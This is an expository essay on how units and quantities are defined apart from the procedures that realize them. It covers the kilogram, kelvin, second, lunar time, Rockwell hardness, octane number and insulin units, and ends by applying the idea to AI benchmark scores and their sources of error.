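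Calculations that combine masses need to account for the common uncertainty of 10 micrograms. Two weights like the one in the earlier example each have an independent uncertainty of 3 micrograms relative to the prototype and a total uncertainty of 10.4 micrograms. Any error in h shifts both masses equally and cancels in their difference, so the uncertainty of the difference is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 micrograms. Treating the two values as independent would give 14.8 micrograms. In the sum of the two masses the same error counts double, so the uncertainty is √(3² + 3² + 20²) ≈ 20.4 micrograms. The common uncertainty also affected anyone who needed a mass in relation to other SI units, for example to calculate a force.

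### A temperature scale that is slightly wrong

The kelvin changed its definition on the same day as the kilogram, and almost no one who uses a thermometer had to do anything. The definition now fixes the Boltzmann constant k, which relates temperature to energy. A laboratory can realize it directly by measuring the speed of sound in argon. At low pressure

T = 3mu²/(5k)

where m is the mass of an argon atom and u the speed of sound. At the triple point of water the speed is about 308 metres per second. To know the temperature to a thousandth of a degree, the laboratory has to measure this speed to about half a millimetre per second, and extrapolate from several pressures. This is slow, expensive work, and few laboratories do it.

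Nearly everyone else relies on the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90), which is a recipe. It assigns temperatures to a set of *fixed points*, such as the freezing points of pure metals, and prescribes which instrument to use between them and which formula to apply. Between 0 °C and about 420 °C, for example, the instrument is a platinum resistance thermometer. A laboratory measures its resistance at three fixed points: the triple point of water (0.01 °C), freezing tin (231.928 °C) and freezing zinc (419.527 °C). It then calculates the ratio W of the resistance at each temperature to the resistance at the triple point of water. The scale includes a reference function W_r, which gives this ratio for an idealized thermometer, and a real thermometer departs from it by

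W − W_r = a(W − 1) + b(W − 1)²

The measurements at tin and zinc determine a and b. From then on, the laboratory can convert any resistance in this range into a temperature.

A temperature obtained by following the recipe has its own symbol, T₉₀, because it is a different quantity from the thermodynamic temperature T in the definition, though both are measured in kelvins. The designers chose the recipe's numbers to bring T₉₀ as close to T as the gas and radiation thermometers of their day allowed. Better instruments have since revealed errors, and in 2011 a working group of the CIPM's thermometry committee published estimates of the difference between T₉₀ and T, which are rounded in the table.

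| Temperature | T − T₉₀, in thousandths of a kelvin | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Triple point of mercury (−38.83 °C) | −3 | 1 |
| Melting point of gallium (29.76 °C) | +4 | 0.4 |
| Boiling point of water (99.97 °C) | +10 | 0.6 |
| Freezing point of silver (961.78 °C) | +46 | 14 |

The first three differences are several times their uncertainties, so they are certainly real, but they matter to only a few people. Between the triple point of water and the melting point of gallium, the true temperature interval is about 0.015 per cent longer than the interval on the scale, so a heat capacity measured there with T₉₀ is about 0.015 per cent too large. The error is irrelevant for an oven or a clinical thermometer.

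T₉₀ itself has some definitional uncertainty, as a person's height does. Some of its ranges overlap, and where they do, the definition allows more than one procedure. At room temperature, a laboratory may calibrate a platinum thermometer with gallium alone or with tin and zinc. Both procedures give a valid T₉₀, but the resulting temperatures differ slightly, usually by less than a thousandth of a degree. Two thermometers calibrated in exactly the same way can also disagree a little between the fixed points, because no two platinum wires are identical.

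The scale remains in use mainly because it is repeatable and fairly cheap. A platinum thermometer is easy to send to a customer, while an acoustic thermometer takes up a room. Correcting the scale would be a nuisance, as it was in 1990, when the boiling point of water on the scale moved from 100 °C to 99.974 °C. Another correction would move it to about 99.984 °C, and every calibration certificate, steam table and industrial standard would have to change too. It is easier to keep T₉₀ and publish the differences between T and T₉₀, so that those who need T can add a correction. At very low and very high temperatures, direct realizations already compete with the scale and may gradually replace it.

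The kelvin's definition and its everyday practice are separate enough that either can change without disturbing the other. The drawback is that most thermometers measure a quantity slightly different from the one in the definition. This does little harm as long as a few laboratories keep measuring the difference.

### When the definition becomes the limit

The second is defined by caesium, but optical clocks now outperform caesium clocks. *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the SI second*, written by Dimarcq and Tavella for the task force preparing the new definition, notes that the best caesium clocks realize the second to about one part in 10¹⁶. Optical clocks, which use laser light to probe atoms or ions at frequencies tens of thousands of times higher than that of caesium, reach one part in 10¹⁸ or better. If they stayed within these limits indefinitely, a caesium clock would be off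 by a second after about 317 million years, and an optical clock after 31.7 billion years.

Laboratories can already use such clocks to realize the second, through the secondary representations for which the CIPM recommends frequencies. For strontium-87 the frequency is about 429 228 004 229 873 Hz, with a relative uncertainty of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. An operator counts that many cycles of the laser, with the help of a frequency comb (a laser that links optical frequencies to ones that electronics can count), and one second has passed. If the clock itself is good to 1 × 10⁻¹⁸, the second it produces is uncertain by

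√((2 × 10⁻¹⁶)² + (1 × 10⁻¹⁸)²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

Nearly all of this is the caesium limit already described, so a better strontium clock does not help.

Physicists can avoid the limit by comparing a strontium clock directly with an ytterbium clock instead of measuring either frequency in hertz. The ratio of the ytterbium frequency to the strontium frequency is about 1.2075. It has no unit, so it does not depend on caesium. The volt was in a similar position in the 1980s, when the most precise results were those that did not have to be expressed in SI units.

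### What a new second has to satisfy

The CIPM's time committee has set mandatory criteria for a new definition of the second. Several optical clocks must reach uncertainties near 10⁻¹⁸, and comparisons between institutes must confirm them. Metrologists must have measured the new reference against caesium well enough to preserve the length of the second. Optical clocks must also contribute regularly to International Atomic Time (TAI), the time scale that the BIPM calculates from clocks around the world, and metrologists must have dependable ways to compare clocks on different continents.

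Some of the criteria have not yet been met. In BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026), the CIPM gave the contribution of optical clocks to TAI as an example, though it thought all the criteria could realistically be fulfilled by 2030. It also noted inconsistencies in some clock comparisons and in the worldwide set of frequency ratios. Three clocks A, B and C are enough to reveal such a problem, because the ratios A/B, B/C and C/A must multiply to exactly one. If the measured product differs from one by 5 parts in 10¹⁷, and the laboratories claim uncertainties ten times smaller, at least one claim is wrong. These inconsistencies seem a more serious obstacle to confidence in the new clocks than the shortfall in TAI contributions, because laboratories can plan more contributions but can't predict when they will find an unknown error.

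Gravity adds a difficulty that hardly affects caesium clocks. Clocks run faster higher up, and Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt* points out that one centimetre of height changes the rate by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁸, as much as the uncertainty of a good optical clock. The definition of the second concerns *proper time*, the time that passes at the clock itself, so it holds at any height. Laboratories need an agreed reference surface when they compare distant clocks or combine them into a single time scale. The article therefore goes a little too far in concluding that a worldwide definition first requires agreement on such a surface.

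### One atom or several

Metrologists have not agreed on what should replace caesium. Some want a single transition again, for example in strontium or ytterbium. A single reference is easy to explain, and a laboratory that owns the right clock can realize the second directly. But all other clocks would remain secondary, and if one of them turned out to be much better, the General Conference would have to change the definition again. Institutes have also invested for decades in different atoms. According to Berliner Zeitung, laboratories around the world are working with 28 species.

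The alternative is an ensemble, in which the definition fixes a weighted geometric mean of several frequencies. With two transitions of equal weight, strontium and ytterbium, the fixed quantity would be

N = √(ν_Sr × ν_Yb) ≈ 471.664 THz

No atom has a transition at this frequency. A laboratory that owns only a strontium clock would have to use the measured ratio between the two:

ν_Sr = N × √(ν_Sr/ν_Yb) ≈ 471.664 THz × 0.91003 ≈ 429.228 THz

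The square root halves the ratio's relative uncertainty, so a ratio known to 6 parts in 10¹⁸ would contribute 3 parts in 10¹⁸ to the uncertainty of the laboratory's second. *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean of Multiple Clock Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to realize a second of this kind.

An ensemble would favour no single atom, and a problem with one member would do less damage. But no SI unit has worked this way before, and a laboratory with one clock could no longer realize the second without a ratio measured by others. It is also unclear what should happen when clocks improve at different speeds. If the weights stay fixed, the definition may come to depend partly on mediocre clocks. If a committee adjusts them, it has to reset N each time to keep the second the same length, and the definition begins to depend on the latest measurements,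 as the consensus value does.

In 2022 the General Conference asked for a proposal on the choice of atoms by its next meeting. It met again in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026 and left the caesium definition in force. According to Berliner Zeitung, the conference recorded in Resolution 4 that no consensus had emerged despite a lively scientific debate, and instructed the CIPM to present a proposal and a date for the change by the next meeting, in 2030. The main problem is therefore no longer accuracy but reaching agreement on a new definition.

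The continuity rule will apply whatever the conference chooses. If it chooses strontium, it will presumably fix the strontium frequency at a value very close to 429 228 004 229 873 Hz, and the caesium frequency will become a measured quantity with an uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

### Keeping time with a second from the past

Keeping a unit the same size when it is redefined can preserve an inconvenient choice for a long time. In 1967 the conference defined the second as 9 192 631 770 cycles of caesium radiation to match an older second, which astronomers had derived from the motions of the Sun and Moon. That older second reflected observations from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and corresponds to 1/86,400 of an average day in about 1820. The Earth has slowed since then, so for most of the atomic era a day has lasted a millisecond or two more than 86,400 seconds. Timekeepers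 have added 27 leap seconds since 1972 to keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, close to the Earth's rotation.

Computers handle leap seconds badly. On 1 July 2012 a leap second disrupted the Amadeus airline reservation system and delayed more than 400 flights by at least two hours, according to Berliner Zeitung. Some large internet companies now spread the extra second over a whole day. This makes each of their seconds longer than an SI second by one part in 86,400, a difference about 10¹¹ times the uncertainty of a good caesium clock. The CIPM complained in its draft that time distributed this way does not conform to the SI unit.

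The Earth's rotation has recently sped up, so a second may have to be removed from UTC for the first time. Experts at a workshop in March 2025 put the probability of this at 30 per cent by 2035. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting of the CIPM* (2026) records that the committee endorsed 20 May 2027 as the date for a new limit on the gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation. The draft sets this limit at one hour, which would avoid adjustments for several centuries. BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) shows that the conference, held in Versailles, adopted a resolution on the continuity of UTC. Practice can damage a good definition that is too awkward to follow, and the remedy here is to change the time scale and keep the unit as it is.

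### One lunar time, several clocks

The Moon has no established timekeeping practice yet, so metrologists can try to separate definition from realization at the start. UTC is unsuitable there because a clock on the Moon gains about 56 microseconds a day on one on the Earth, according to Tahiti Infos' *Quelle heure est-il sur la Lune ?* (2026). Light travels about 17 kilometres in that time, and locating a spacecraft to within a metre requires time accurate to within a few nanoseconds. The SI second works on the Moon because it is a unit of proper time, but the Moon still lacks an agreed *time scale*, a rule for giving every event a date that all users share.

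UTC shows how such a scale can have one definition and many realizations. BIPM calculates it afterwards from about 500 atomic clocks, so no clock displays it exactly. National laboratories each run a local version, UTC(k), where k stands for the laboratory, and BIPM publishes how far each one was from UTC. IOAG, a forum in which space agencies coordinate their operations, uses the same notation for the Moon. It describes TCL(k) and TL(k) as local versions of a lunar scale, each maintained by one organization, and leaves open whether anyone should also compute a coordinated International Lunar Time.

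TCL and TL are the two candidates for the definition. The International Astronomical Union defined Lunar Coordinate Time, TCL, in 2024. It corresponds to an imaginary clock that travels with the Moon but is unaffected by the Moon's gravity. A real clock on the surface runs about 2.7 microseconds a day slower than TCL. TL would include a fixed correction for this difference, so that surface clocks could follow it without adjustment. The CIPM's draft favours neither outright, but notes that TCL would satisfy scientific needs and that a corrected version would require extra astronomical parameters. Some space agencies prefer a corrected version because they consider it more practical.

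The correction also requires a reference surface for the Moon, equivalent to sea level on Earth. Participants at a workshop in Vienna in February 2026 agreed that an international working group should set a conventional value for this surface. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* gives the workshop's condition that the value be "not fixed by the first mission that will land on the Moon". Otherwise, one agency's early choice could become everyone's reference, as a particular cylinder once did for mass.

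In June, the CIPM decided that there must be a single lunar reference time scale, even if several organizations realize it. Its January draft had referred to "the correct realization of lunar reference time scales". BIPM's *Session II of the 115th meeting of the CIPM* (2026) records the change to "the realizations of the lunar reference time scale". The General Conference adopted the lunar resolution on 15 October. According to WAM's *UAE takes part in 28th meeting of General Conference on Weights and Measures in Versailles* (2026), the resolution supports further work on the scale and on ways to compare it with UTC. The choice between TCL and TL, the reference surface and the responsibility for a network of lunar clocks are still undecided, and the first agency to land a good clock may not wait for these decisions. Metrologists have thus agreed that the definition must be separate from its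 realizations before agreeing on the definition itself.

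## Quantities defined by a procedure or a reference material

In its preface to the SI Brochure, BIPM describes the 2019 definitions as the first complete set that refers to no physical standard, material property or description of a measurement. Many useful quantities can't be defined that way. Toolmakers buy steel by its Rockwell hardness, drivers buy petrol by its octane number, and people with diabetes inject insulin in international units. Laboratories work hard to agree on all three, but a hardness of 60 or an octane number of 95 can only be defined by describing a particular machine, and for decades the unit of insulin depended on a batch of powder.

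### Rockwell hardness

To measure hardness on the Rockwell C scale, an operator presses a diamond cone into the metal with a force of 98.0665 newtons, the weight of 10 kilograms, and records the depth. The machine raises the force to 1,470.9975 newtons, holds it for 5 seconds and returns to the smaller force. After another 4 seconds, the operator records the depth again. If the dent has become deeper by h, the hardness is

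HRC = 100 − h / (0.002 mm)

A good knife blade might give h = 0.080 mm, which makes its hardness 60 HRC.

BIPM's *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition* specifies these forces and times, along with a cone angle of 120 degrees, a tip radius of 200 micrometres, a temperature of 23 °C and a speed of 30 micrometres per second near full load. Metal keeps creeping under the diamond, so a longer hold makes a deeper dent and gives a lower number. Laboratories agreed on a hold of 5 seconds, but the number it gives is no closer to the "true" hardness than the number from a 6-second hold.

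*Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) classifies hardness as an ordinal quantity, meaning that it ranks materials without measuring how far apart they are. For example, a steel of 60 HRC is harder than one of 30 HRC, but not twice as hard.

Most companies follow test methods from the standards organizations ASTM International or ISO, which allow a range of values for many settings so that machines of different designs can comply. This is good enough for a supplier and a customer, but it left national laboratories free to choose different values. *Report of the Working Group on Hardness (WGH) Activities (2005)* (Germak and Low, 2005) includes a survey from 2002. ISO allowed a hold of 2 to 6 seconds at full load, and the laboratories reported 3, 4, 5, 5.5 and 6 seconds, and in one case 10. For fairly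 soft steel, each extra second lowers the result by about 0.07 points, so two laboratories that both followed the standard could differ by 0.2 points because of hold time alone.

Differences between laboratories in the speed of the diamond are harder to correct, because no single correction works across the whole scale. ISO allowed 20 to 40 micrometres per second. According to the same report's figures, going from the slowest to the fastest permitted speed lowers the result by about 0.4 points for soft steel, has no effect in the middle of the scale, and raises it by about 0.6 points for hard steel.

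In a guide written around 2000, NIST explained that no Rockwell hardness scale had a precise international definition, so countries used their own. The American definition specified NIST's own machine, with a particular diamond and test cycle. When NIST began selling steel reference blocks in 1998, its scale differed from the one American industry had been using, most of all for hard steels. Some companies had to buy a new diamond before their machines could pass a check against the new blocks.

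The working group on hardness of the CIPM's mass committee set out to replace the ranges with single values. Its members wanted the most repeatable test possible, which for some settings meant values outside the industrial limits. Low and colleagues report that, after a robust debate, the group stayed inside the limits and chose stable values there. With a more repeatable test that industry didn't use, national laboratories would have agreed closely with each other, but their results would not have matched the hardness that industry measures.

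The group debated how to round the forces. The original method specified 10 and 150 kilograms-force, and the industrial standards had converted these to newtons and rounded the results. The group kept all the digits because many national machines apply the force with weights adjusted to the exact conversion. Rounding the larger force to 1,471 newtons would change the hardness of soft steel by only about 0.0001 points, so the choice matters only because there should be a single definition.

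The diamond itself is a bigger problem. In Germak and Low's example calculation, a machine has an uncertainty of 0.06 points at the 95 per cent level. But the report also describes diamonds whose results still differed by up to 0.3 points either way after correction for their measured shape, for reasons that were not completely clear. The written definition evidently left out something about diamonds that affects the result. NIST describes earlier tests in five national laboratories, which showed that tight control of the shape significantly improves agreement. Other Rockwell scales use a tungsten carbide ball, which flattens slightly under load. The working group has discussed whether to define the ball's chemistry or its stiffness. Another proposal is to keep a large stockpile of balls that would define the ball for national laboratories, which would make hardness depend on a set of manufactured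 objects, as mass once did.

When laboratories agree on all this, their hardness numbers are comparable. COOMET, a regional metrology organization, reported good agreement among the national laboratories of Germany, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the Czech Republic. But the numbers can't be reliably related to other quantities. According to NIST, no general method accurately converts a number from one of ASTM's 30 Rockwell scales to another, or to tensile strength.

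Hardness numbers from different decades are also only loosely comparable. Low and colleagues expect the definitions to improve as the test methods do. An improved method of measuring length gets closer to a value the definition already fixes. An improved hardness test can only be more repeatable, easier to reproduce or more useful, and each new definition, strictly speaking, introduces a new quantity under the old name.

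### Octane number

Petrol knocks when part of the mixture in the cylinder ignites by itself ahead of the flame. A fuel's octane number indicates how well it resists knock. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Research Octane Number of Spark-Ignition Engine Fuel* (2025) defines the scale using mixtures of two pure liquids. Isooctane, which resists knock well, has the number 100, and n-heptane, which knocks easily, has the number 0. A mixture with 95 per cent isooctane by volume has the number 95. Any other fuel gets the number of the mixture that knocks equally hard in a specified engine.

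The engine has one cylinder, and an operator can change its compression while it runs. In the 2024 edition, ASTM sets the speed at 600 revolutions per minute, the spark at 13 degrees before the piston reaches the top of its stroke, and the intake air at 52 °C when air pressure is normal. ASTM also says it knows of only one supplier of complete new engines.

The operator adjusts the compression until the sample knocks at a standard intensity, then runs two reference mixtures, one that knocks harder and one that knocks less. Suppose the sample reads 50 on the knock meter, a 94 mixture reads 58 and a 96 mixture reads 44. The octane number is

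94 + 2 × (58 − 50) / (58 − 44) ≈ 95.1

Much of the variation between engines cancels out because the sample and the reference fuels run in the same cylinder on the same day, so refineries in Texas and Rotterdam can get comparable results. They can also buy or make fresh isooctane and n-heptane whenever they need to, since any sufficiently pure sample will do.

Above an octane number of 100, no mixture of the two liquids can match the fuel, so the reference is isooctane with a measured dose of tetraethyllead. ASTM then takes the octane number from an empirical relationship.

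Laboratories also check their engines with toluene mixtures whose accepted octane numbers come from earlier tests in many laboratories. If an engine gives the wrong number, the operator may adjust the temperature of the intake air by up to 22 °C to correct it. The accepted octane number thus takes priority over the specified air temperature. This keeps engines in agreement, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that each one follows the specified procedure closely.

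A different procedure gives a different octane number. The Motor method uses the same two reference liquids and the same type of engine as the Research method, but harsher conditions. An ordinary petrol might score 95 in the Research test and 85 in the Motor test, and both results would be correct. American pumps display the average of the two, which would be 90 for this fuel, so a European driver who looks for 95 in the United States may buy petrol with a higher octane rating than the car needs.

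Neither test fully represents a car on the road. Engineers have described the knock resistance of a fuel in a given engine as

(1 − K) × Research number + K × Motor number

where K depends on the engine and how it is running. In the early 1930s K was about 1, so the Motor number predicted knock on the road. In many modern engines K is negative. For K = −0.5, the petrol above has an effective value of 1.5 × 95 − 0.5 × 85 = 100. A second petrol with a Research number of 95 and a Motor number of 88 has an effective value of only 98.5, although an American pump would rate it higher, at 91.5. The reference liquids have stayed the same and laboratories still agree, but the number has become a poorer guide to what drivers want to know.

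### International units and the replacement of a batch

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses international units for vaccines, hormones, clotting factors and other biological products whose mass doesn't predict their activity well enough. Each unit is the activity of a stated amount of one prepared batch. The SI Brochure leaves these units to WHO because scientists don't understand the biological effects well enough to express them in physical and chemical terms.

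In the early 1920s, researchers in Toronto defined a unit of insulin by a procedure that measured how far a dose lowered a fasting rabbit's blood sugar. But rabbits' responses vary with breed, diet and other factors, so different laboratories could assign different numbers of units to the same vial. The British physiologist Henry Dale promoted a stable dry powder as the reference instead. An international conference adopted it in 1925 and set one unit equal to the activity of 0.125 milligrams of the powder.

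A laboratory could now inject some rabbits with the standard powder and others with a sample of its own insulin, and find the doses that had the same effect. If its rabbits were unusually sensitive, both doses became smaller and their ratio stayed the same. This works only if the sample acts like the standard at a higher or lower concentration. If the ratio is 2 at low doses and 3 at high doses, the sample has no single potency.

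Every test uses up some powder, so the batch eventually has to be replaced. The organizers send samples of the old and new batches to several laboratories, which compare the two using their own animals and methods. The combined results give the number of units per milligram of the new batch. The insulin batch has been replaced this way three times.

| International standard for insulin | Units per milligram | Mass of one unit, in milligrams |
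|---|---|---|
| First, 1925 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Second, 1935 | 22 | 0.0455 |
| Third, 1952 | 24.5 | 0.0408 |
| Fourth, 1958 | 24.0 | 0.0417 |

The large change in 1935 came from better purification. The powder had become almost three times as strong, but one unit was meant to have the same effect as before. The change was much smaller in 1958, when the fourth standard was a mixture of 52 per cent cattle insulin and 48 per cent pig insulin. Laboratories of the time typically tested insulin by counting how many mice convulsed after an injection, or by measuring the blood sugar of rabbits. The value assigned to the new powder implies that about 2 per cent more of it was needed for the same effect, since 24.5/1.02 ≈ 24.0.

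Patients and doctors did not have to change doses in 1958, which is the main achievement of such a replacement. But the error in comparing the new batch with the old one carries over into the new unit. If each of the three replacements had an independent uncertainty of 2 per cent, the unit of 1958 could differ from the unit of 1925 by about √3 × 2 ≈ 3.5 per cent. Once the old powder has run out or decayed, nobody can repeat the comparison. Nor can laboratories recover the unit of 1925 from a constant of nature, as they can today's kilogram.

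WHO normally assigns the unit value without an uncertainty because the batch defines the unit, just as the old prototype had a mass of exactly one kilogram. The comparison that led to the value had an uncertainty, but the committee leaves it out when it adopts the result.

A reference material can also become a poor match for a product when the product changes. A single mixed powder was a reasonable reference for the insulin that pharmacies sold in 1958. By the 1980s, manufacturers were producing human insulin in quantity. It differs slightly from cattle and pig insulin, and the mixed powder was a poor match for the pure human product. In 1986 WHO established separate standards for human, cattle and pig insulin.

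### The problem of coordination

Every quantity starts out with a problem similar to that of hardness and octane number. Testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms means plotting its volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. If that thermometer contains alcohol, someone must first establish that alcohol expands evenly. Philosophers call this the problem of coordination, in which testing a theory about what a procedure measures requires using that same procedure.

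The American physicist Percy Bridgman faced this problem when he worked at pressures beyond the range of existing gauges. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, known as operationalism, length measured with a rod and length measured with light are different concepts. People may use the same word for both where the results agree, provided they remember that the agreement is an empirical finding and could fail.

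Operationalism fits Rockwell hardness very well. The main objection to operationalism is that it leaves no room for a procedure to be wrong. When Germany's PTB corrected its analysis of the oxygen on its silicon spheres, a strict operationalist would have to say that PTB had started measuring a new quantity. Physicists would say that PTB had been measuring mass all along and had now removed an error, which seems a much better description.

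In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people escaped from the circle in thermometry. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50 degrees, and of the thermometer liquids he tried, mercury came closest to the expected values. But his argument assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

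In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by several degrees near 350 °C. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, although he had not shown that it expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature in a way that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to correct air thermometers.

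Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The usual objection is that iteration may only make a system more consistent, and that a community that started from a different standard might arrive at a different but equally consistent scale. Octane testing illustrates the concern. Decades of refinement have kept the engines in agreement but haven't kept the number relevant to modern cars. Regnault's test could rule out bad thermometers, but people needed a theory to know what the good ones measured.

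In *Making Time* (2016), the philosopher Eran Tal examines how metrologists maintain Coordinated Universal Time. Each laboratory models its caesium clock, including the effects of gravity, stray fields and heat, and uses the model to calculate what an ideal clock would show. In Tal's account, these models connect the definition of the second to the physical clocks, and metrologists adjust the models when clocks disagree.

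Tal's account matches the practice described in earlier sections better than operationalism does, but it may make agreement too easy. With enough adjustable corrections, laboratories could make almost any set of instruments agree, as octane laboratories do to some extent by adjusting their intake air. Tal can reply that corrections also have to fit physical theory and other measurements. I find this reply convincing for clocks, but its strength depends on how much independent evidence there is for each correction.

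### When a definition can stand apart from its procedures

A little algebra shows what this evidence has to include. Let x be the value that the definition gives to some object, and suppose that two methods yield

a = x + α and b = x + β

where α and β are their errors. A laboratory with only the first method sees a, and however often it repeats the measurement, it can't tell how much of the result is x and how much is a constant error. An operationalist removes the problem by declaring α to be zero.

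To do better, the laboratory needs a theory that links the definition to effects it can observe. It can then calculate corrections and estimate the remaining error, u_a, before it sees anyone else's result. Without a theory, x isn't meaningful. Rockwell hardness lacks such a theory. Physicists can study how creep affects the dent, but no equation gives a hardness independent of the test, so there is no value that a longer or shorter hold would measure more accurately.

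A second method then makes it possible to test the estimates. Subtracting the two results gives

a − b = α − β

The unknown x cancels, so the difference contains only errors. If these are independent, the difference should usually be no larger than about 2√(u_a² + u_b²). An additional error γ that both methods share also cancels, so the methods need to differ in their physics, their reference materials and ideally the people who run them. Ten identical octane engines tuned to the same toluene mixtures don't meet this requirement.

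Finally, the results have to agree within their stated uncertainties, and those uncertainties have to be small enough for the intended use. Two methods that differ by 15 micrograms agree if each has a stated uncertainty of 500 micrograms, but they are of little use to someone who needs a kilogram to within 50 micrograms. The Kibble balance and the silicon sphere agree with much smaller uncertainties, which is why the kilogram can be defined without reference to either method.

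When two methods disagree, the failed test is informative only if people regard the disagreement as an error. Metrologists look for a mistake when two kilogram experiments differ, but nobody looks for one when the Research and Motor octane methods differ by 10 points, because no theory predicts that the two engines should give the same number.

Insulin shows that a quantity can move from one group to the other. Chemists worked out insulin's structure in the 1950s and later learned to separate it from impurities and measure its amount by chromatography. Biological tests confirmed that the amount of intact insulin predicts the effect on blood sugar. The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets official quality standards for medicines in Europe, now equates one unit with 0.0347 milligrams of human insulin. A manufacturer can trace a dose to the kilogram, and if the reference insulin were lost, chemists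 could prepare and weigh more.

The activity of factor VIII, a protein that helps blood to clot, is still measured against a reference batch. Chemists can weigh the protein, but its activity also depends on its shape and on how it interacts with other substances in the blood. Two common tests, one based on clotting time and the other on a colour reaction, can differ by tens of per cent for some engineered versions of the protein. Weighing cannot replace the reference batch until somebody can explain such differences well enough to correct for them.

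## Defining an AI capability apart from its test set

Many AI benchmarks resemble the Rockwell hardness test, because the test procedure defines what the score means. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a proposed common language for writing benchmarks, treats a program, a scoring function and a dataset as a complete specification. Anyone who has all three can repeat the test exactly, which is very useful, but the result describes only that dataset. To treat a capability more like mass, evaluators would have to describe the tasks they care about first, then treat any particular dataset as a sample of those tasks.

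### The quantity to measure

Suppose a software company wants to know how often an AI system can fix the faults that its customers report. Its target task distribution, D, could be the 5,000 faults that customers reported last year, each with a weight w(t) of 1/5,000. Let p(t) be the system's expected score on task t, meaning the average it would get if it attempted the task from scratch many times. The measurand is the weighted average

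θ = Σ w(t) × p(t)

over all the tasks in D.

The value of p(t) depends on the scoring rule, for example 1 point if the repaired program works and 0 if it doesn't. It also depends on the conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes among these how evaluators access the system, its settings, the tools it may use and its budget of text or queries. A system that can run its own tests for an hour will probably fix more faults than the same system with a single attempt, so θ has no single value until the company states the conditions.

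In practice the company runs the system on some of the tasks, and the average score is an estimate of θ. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, make the same distinction between a *target parameter* and its statistical estimator. They want evaluators to specify an amount, a concept, the instances and the population the instances come from. One of their examples measures a tutoring system's mathematical reasoning by its average (amount) performance (concept) on questions (instances) from a Korean mathematics exam (population).

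### One score, two claims

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model answers 155 of them correctly, or 78 per cent. If the claim is about the wider population of such questions, the 198 are a sample, and the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 198) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. If the claim is about those 198 questions, item sampling contributes nothing, because they are the entire population.

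*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), formally distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of questions.

Both claims are also subject to noise, because models often give different answers to the same question. If the model always got 133 of the questions right, always missed 21 and had an even chance on the other 44, one run would measure benchmark accuracy with a standard error of √(44 × 0.25) ≈ 3.3 questions, or 1.7 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce this to 0.5 points. The standard error for generalized accuracy would fall only from 2.9 to 2.5 points, because rerunning the same questions provides no information about questions outside the set.

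The report tests its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully claim a lead on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence of a lead on similar questions. The report also recommends a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. This narrows the uncertainty without new data but requires more assumptions, which evaluators have to check.

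NIST only partly separates the capability from the test set, because it describes the wider population as questions "similar to those in the benchmark". Evaluators therefore infer the definition from one realization, whereas the kilogram's definition comes before the experiments that realize it. GPQA-Diamond is also not a random sample, because its questions were selected as ones that experts could answer and most non-experts could not. The figure of 2.9 points is therefore right only if the questions behave like a random sample from a population that nobody has described independently of the benchmark.

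### Errors that more items do not remove

To return to the software company, suppose 80 per cent of its faults are small and 20 per cent are large. The system fixes 80 per cent of the small ones and 30 per cent of the large ones, so

θ = 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent

The company doesn't know this. It tests the system on 200 faults from public software projects. All the figures in this table are invented.

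| Source of error | What happens in the example | Effect on the score, in points | Do more items from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item sampling | Another 200 faults would give a slightly different score | ± 2.7 | Yes, the error shrinks as 1/√n |
| Wrong population | Only 5 per cent of the public faults are large | + 7.5 | No |
| Faulty items | For 4 per cent of the items, the automatic tests reject correct fixes that differ from the original one | − 3.1 | No |
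| Scoring error | On the other items, the tests accept 10 per cent of wrong fixes | + 2.2 | No |
| Contamination | The system memorized the original fixes for 10 per cent of the items during training | + 2.3 | No |
| Changed conditions | The system gets more time in the test than it will get at work | + 3.0 | No |

The effects other than sampling error add up to 11.9 points, so the company should expect a score of about 82 per cent. Using 20,000 items from the same source would reduce the sampling error to 0.3 points, but the expected score would still be about 82 per cent, even though the system fixes 70 per cent of the company's faults. Similarly, weighing for longer with a Kibble balance averages out random scatter but not the effect of a tilted coil.

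Each of these errors needs its own remedy. The company can correct for the wrong population by scoring small and large faults separately and applying its own weights. Somebody has to read a sample of the fixes to find faulty items and scoring errors. Keeping test items secret protects against contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

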